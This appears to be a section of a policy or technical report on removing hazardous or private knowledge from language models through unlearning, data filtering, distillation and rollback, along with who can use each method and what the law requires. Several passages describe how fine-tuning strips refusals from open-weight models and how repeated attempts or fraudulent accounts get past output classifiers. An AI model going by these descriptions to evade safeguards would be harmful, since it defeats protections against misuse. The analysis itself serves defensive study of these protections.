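The best evidence that something other than size drives collateral loss comes from an experiment that held size constant. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six models using Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia set-up, with the same biology articles as the forget set. They varied the share of training steps that used SGTM from 0% to 100%, which separated biology from the other subjects to different degrees. They then applied the same three unlearning methods to every model, instead of deleting the weights that SGTM had set aside.

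They then compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. With RMU and a form of gradient ascent, the ordinary model lost about four times as much on the retained subjects as the models with the best-separated biology. With a third method, which pushes the weights away from their original values, the ratio was about 1.3 and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. SGTM may have changed the models in other ways, but neither the amount of biology nor the unlearning method can explain the difference.

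The effect of unlearning also depends on the order in which a model learned its training data. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then made them unlearn the dataset that had taught them to refuse unsafe requests. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the model had learned that dataset first, but by only 2.9 when that dataset came last. Across the models, the resulting change in mathematics scores also varied by more than 20% depending on the order.

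A method that uses only the forget set has no information about the training order, so it can't match the retrained model in every case. A target that entered training late is the easiest to remove by returning to a checkpoint but, given these results, may be among the slowest to remove by gradient ascent.

The meaning of "size" depends on whether the developer wants to remove documents or a capability. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) call removing documents *untraining* and reserve *unlearning* for removing a capability. Yoon and colleagues prefer the reverse.

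The documents on the list are the target for the 300 people but only a sample of it for virology, where the list's length is a poor measure of how much knowledge must be removed. The sample may also leave out parts of the subject. *SHRED* (2026) notes that the WMDP forget sets don't include every concept the tests cover, so its method, which changes predictions on selected tokens in the forget set, can miss the rest.

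The number of unrelated things to remove is a better guide to difficulty than the number of documents or tokens, because a sample can represent a uniform subject but not a set of unrelated records. By that measure, a few hundred people can be a larger target than a whole scientific field, and a news archive with millions of separately worded articles is larger than either.

A developer can also measure the difficulty of unlearning directly, by trying several methods on the finished model and testing each result. The developer won't have a filtered model of the same size for comparison, but can afford to compare a smaller pair of models instead, one filtered and one unlearned.

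## Who is able to retrain, distill or unlearn?

Few organisations that use language models could choose freely among these methods. Filtering requires the pretraining corpus, rollback requires early checkpoints, and distillation requires the teacher's weights and a lot of compute. Unlearning requires only the model's weights and a small set of examples.

| | What it holds | Routes open to it | What fits its main threat |
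|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a closed model | Corpus, checkpoints, compute, weights | All | Classifiers and account controls now, filtering in the next planned run |
| Developer that publishes weights | The same | All, but only before release | Filtering, tested with a fine-tuning attack |
| Firm that adapts published weights | Weights, its own data, some compute | Unlearning, sometimes distillation, and rollback within its own training | Classifiers around the model, or a base model that its developer filtered |
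| Customer of an interface | Prompts and answers | None | Filters in its own product, or a different model |

### Developers of closed models

A company that keeps its weights private mainly has to worry about users who ask for dangerous help through its interface. Every request passes through its servers, so the company can run one classifier on the request and another on the answer, and block the exchange if either flags a problem. It can also improve the classifiers at any time and close the accounts of people who keep trying.

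Closing accounts matters as much as a classifier's accuracy. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of dangerous requests, independently each time. Someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one request through (1 − 0.99^100). If the company closes the account after three blocked requests, the chance falls to about 3%. This assumes that people can't easily open new accounts, which is doubtful. According to a 2026 report by the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, federal investigations found that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from American models.

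The companies' documents describe several layers of protection. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers model training, safeguards during use, account monitoring and a trusted access programme. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

These layers let a company sell an ability it would not release to everyone. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by requiring stronger safeguards. Removing the ability from the weights would also have taken it from the people who find and repair such flaws.

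Filtering the training data can benefit a closed model too, because classifiers offer no protection once somebody has stolen the weights. OpenAI built filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) content for GPT-4o, a closed model, and later reused them for a model with public weights.

### Developers that publish their weights

People who download a model can leave out the classifiers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could fine-tune the two open-weight models to bypass refusals, and that OpenAI could not then add protections or revoke access. It also tells businesses that they may have to recreate for themselves the protections that surround OpenAI's closed models.

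Training a model to refuse doesn't solve this. The House chairmen's report estimates that a few thousand dollars of computing would be enough to strip the safeguards from a model made by the Chinese developer Zhipu. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had identified that model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date.

Developers therefore have to finish removal before release, and test the model by attacking it. OpenAI fine-tuned its own gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Its safety advisory group concluded that even these versions didn't reach the company's High threshold in either area. OpenAI also found that on most biology tests, at least one existing open model scored nearly as well as the fine-tuned version without such fine-tuning.

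OpenAI took this second finding as evidence that the release would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. This is reasonable for a single release, since removing knowledge from a model prevents little harm if a similar model supplies it. But each new model is compared with earlier releases, so a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, could make a lot of dangerous knowledge available without any of them counting as a significant advance.

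The Chinese company Moonshot AI has adopted a similar standard. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company aims not to release weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability". For Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and the reinforcement learning environments, while trying to keep general coding skill. Filtering the environments matters because a model can learn to break into systems by practising as well as by reading.

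On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The failure rate doubled, but the model still did better than its predecessor. Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming, so removing it looks more like removing multiplication from arithmetic than removing Korean from English. The comparison doesn't measure how quickly fine-tuning on security data would close the gap.

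### What do laboratories disclose about filtering?

OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss states that the company filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", but does not give the amount removed. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), an OpenAI paper on the same models, adds that the company downsampled several biology-related datasets by a factor of about two, which is one of the few such figures any large developer has published.

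Halving a dataset probably does little by itself. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time with all the examples (odds of 99 to 1) and 50% of the time with none (1 to 1). With half the examples left, Marosi and Antal's formula for missed examples gives odds of 0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × 1 = 50 to 1, so the model would still be right 98% of the time. Most of any protection in gpt-oss would therefore have to come from the filter, and OpenAI hasn't published the filter's separate effect.

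Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment on filtering training data, but they didn't report what share of the text they removed or say that the company had filtered the training data of any Claude model it sells. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool, so the models trained with and without filtering used the same number of examples. A developer with more text than it needs can do the same and avoid repeating documents.

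Google is less specific about what it filters. NVIDIA, which hosts Google's open-weight Gemma 4, describes the training data as filtered for child sexual abuse material, sensitive data, quality and safety. The safety filter could cover dual-use virology, but NVIDIA doesn't say which subjects it covers. Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model, mentions "safety filtering" in equally general terms.

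| Model | Target of the filter | Amount disclosed | Effect disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) | Harmful content, especially biosecurity | Several biology datasets roughly halved | None for the filter alone |
| Research models (Anthropic, 2025) | CBRN weapons | None | 33.7% to 30.8% on WMDP |
| Gemma 4 (Google, 2026) | Child sexual abuse material, sensitive data, quality, safety | None | None |
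| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, 2026) | Cyber-related data | None | 90.5% to 81.0% on its own test |

O'Brien and colleagues attribute this secrecy to competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits. A detailed account of what a company removed would also reveal much about what it had collected. Because of the secrecy, outsiders can find out whether a company filtered its data thoroughly only by attacking the finished model.

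No major laboratory appears to have reported using unlearning or unlearn-then-distill to remove a whole domain from a production model. The evidence suggests two reasons. Classifiers already do much of what unlearning would do for a closed model, while leaving the knowledge available to trusted customers. For an open-weight model, ordinary unlearning is too easy to reverse, and unlearn-then-distill has worked well only on very small models.

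### Firms that build on someone else's weights

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the House chairmen's finding that American companies have adopted Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The three companies in the chairmen's investigation show how much such firms differ.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The model is closed to those users because they can't access its weights, so Airbnb can put classifiers around it as OpenAI does. Removing virology from Airbnb's copy would barely improve biosecurity, since anyone can download the original. Airbnb would have better reasons to remove personal data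 or copyrighted text that its assistant might repeat. A filter on the answers, perhaps with some unlearning, is proportionate to that risk.

Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, does much heavier training. It built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Moonshot said the work involved continued pretraining and reinforcement learning with a lot of compute (quoted in Willison, 2026). Such a firm might have enough compute for the distillation in UNDO. It would still lack the original corpus, and Lee and colleagues blamed that lack for some of the damage when they tried UNDO on Gemma.

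Most developers who adapt a downloaded model cannot retrain it from scratch. OpenAI used 2.1 million processor-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, about 134 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used for one of their models. Even a firm that could afford that much computing would usually have neither the training data nor the early checkpoints, though the K2 Team publishes both. A developer can still use rollback to remove documents it added in its own training, by starting again from the weights it downloaded.

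An adapter can also undo a filter by accident. If it continues pretraining on a large body of code that includes reports and tests of security flaws, it could teach a filtered model some of what the original developer left out. The adapter may not know there was a filter. Anysphere's customers, in turn, learned which model Composer 2 was based on only after an independent developer identified it. The chairmen recommend an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models behind a product. The list would be more useful here if it also recorded what each developer had filtered.

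An adapter's most practical option is often to switch to a base model that someone else has filtered. DoorDash, the third company, told investigators that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one embedded in a larger system would take about six months.

### Do licences allow distillation?

Open-weight licences mostly permit retraining, distillation and unlearning. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets people modify the model, sell the result and keep their changes private. DeepSeek released R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, under the MIT licence and explicitly allows users to distill it into other models.

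Other licences attach conditions. Google's terms for the earlier Gemma models, including the Gemma 2 family on which Lee and colleagues tested UNDO, define a "model derivative" to include any model distilled from Gemma to perform similarly, so Google's restrictions on use apply even to a student trained from scratch. Meta's July 2024 licence for Llama 3.1 lets developers train other models on Llama's output, but any such model they distribute must have a name beginning with "Llama". According to the House chairmen, newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A company that has already downloaded an older model can normally keep using it under the old terms.

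OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using the output of its closed models to develop competing models, and Anthropic's commercial terms contain a similar ban. Even with permission, a customer could not use unlearn-then-distill through an ordinary interface, because it gives no access to the teacher's weights and usually returns only text or the scores of a few likely tokens.

### Customers of an interface

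A customer without the weights can instruct the model to avoid a subject, screen its answers, or ask the provider to address the problem. None of these steps removes knowledge from the model. Screening may be enough for a hospital or a school, whose main concern is what its own users see.

Screening doesn't help an analyst avoid look-ahead bias, because knowledge of later events can influence a forecast without appearing in it. Merchant and Levy's adjustment works only if the interface exposes the model's raw scores. The analyst can instead choose a model whose training data ended early enough. The gpt-oss models, for example, have a knowledge cutoff of June 2024. They are suitable for testing forecasts of later events, provided nobody has updated them or connected them to a search engine, but they are too recent for a test on the mergers of 2015. The provider also can't retire weights that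 the analyst has downloaded.

### What can the law require?

Under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the European Union since May 2018, people have a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when a company collected it unlawfully or they have withdrawn consent. The company normally has one month to respond, and can extend this by two months for complex requests. A developer can remove records from a training corpus in that time, but if it receives requests every week, it can't train a new frontier model for each one.

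The regulation doesn't mention model weights, so whether it applies to them depends largely on whether they contain personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted on 17 December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract people's data from it, deliberately or by accident. The board says a company could consider unlearning when a person shows that a model repeats their data. It also confirms that regulators can order a company to erase unlawfully processed data or, if that isn't enough and the measure is proportionate, the model itself.

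American regulators have ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with its users' pictures. It imposed similar orders on the weight-loss company WW International in 2022 and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023. None of these cases concerned a large language model. An order of this kind would probably rule out both unlearning and distillation, because each produces a model derived from the forbidden one. The company would have to retrain, or return to a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on the data.

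Courts disagree about whether a model contains the works it was trained on. In a case brought by Getty Images, the High Court in London held on 4 November 2025 that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy, because they didn't store the pictures. A week later, a regional court in Munich ruled that OpenAI's models did contain copies of German song lyrics they had memorised. By that court's reasoning, blocking recitation with an output filter would leave the copy in place, so the developer would have to change the weights. A method such as SHIFT, which removed mostly the wording of news articles, could be enough for that.

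Dangerous knowledge falls under different rules. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, calls for protections that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer releases the model. The chapter lists filtering the training data as its first example, followed by others such as screening inputs and outputs and training the model to refuse, but none of these is compulsory. A developer that publishes its model's weights would still find it hard to meet the standard with screening or refusals alone.

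The AI Act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Google (2026) published one for Gemma 4, and states there that the model isn't a modification of an earlier one. The official template covers the removal of illegal content, but most expert virology is legal to publish, so a developer can complete the template without disclosing whether it removed any virology.

Adapters can also take on a developer's duties. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Unlearning uses thousands of times less compute than that limit. A strong UNDO run would exceed it, so an adapter that chose UNDO because it is more robust would also take on more regulatory duties.
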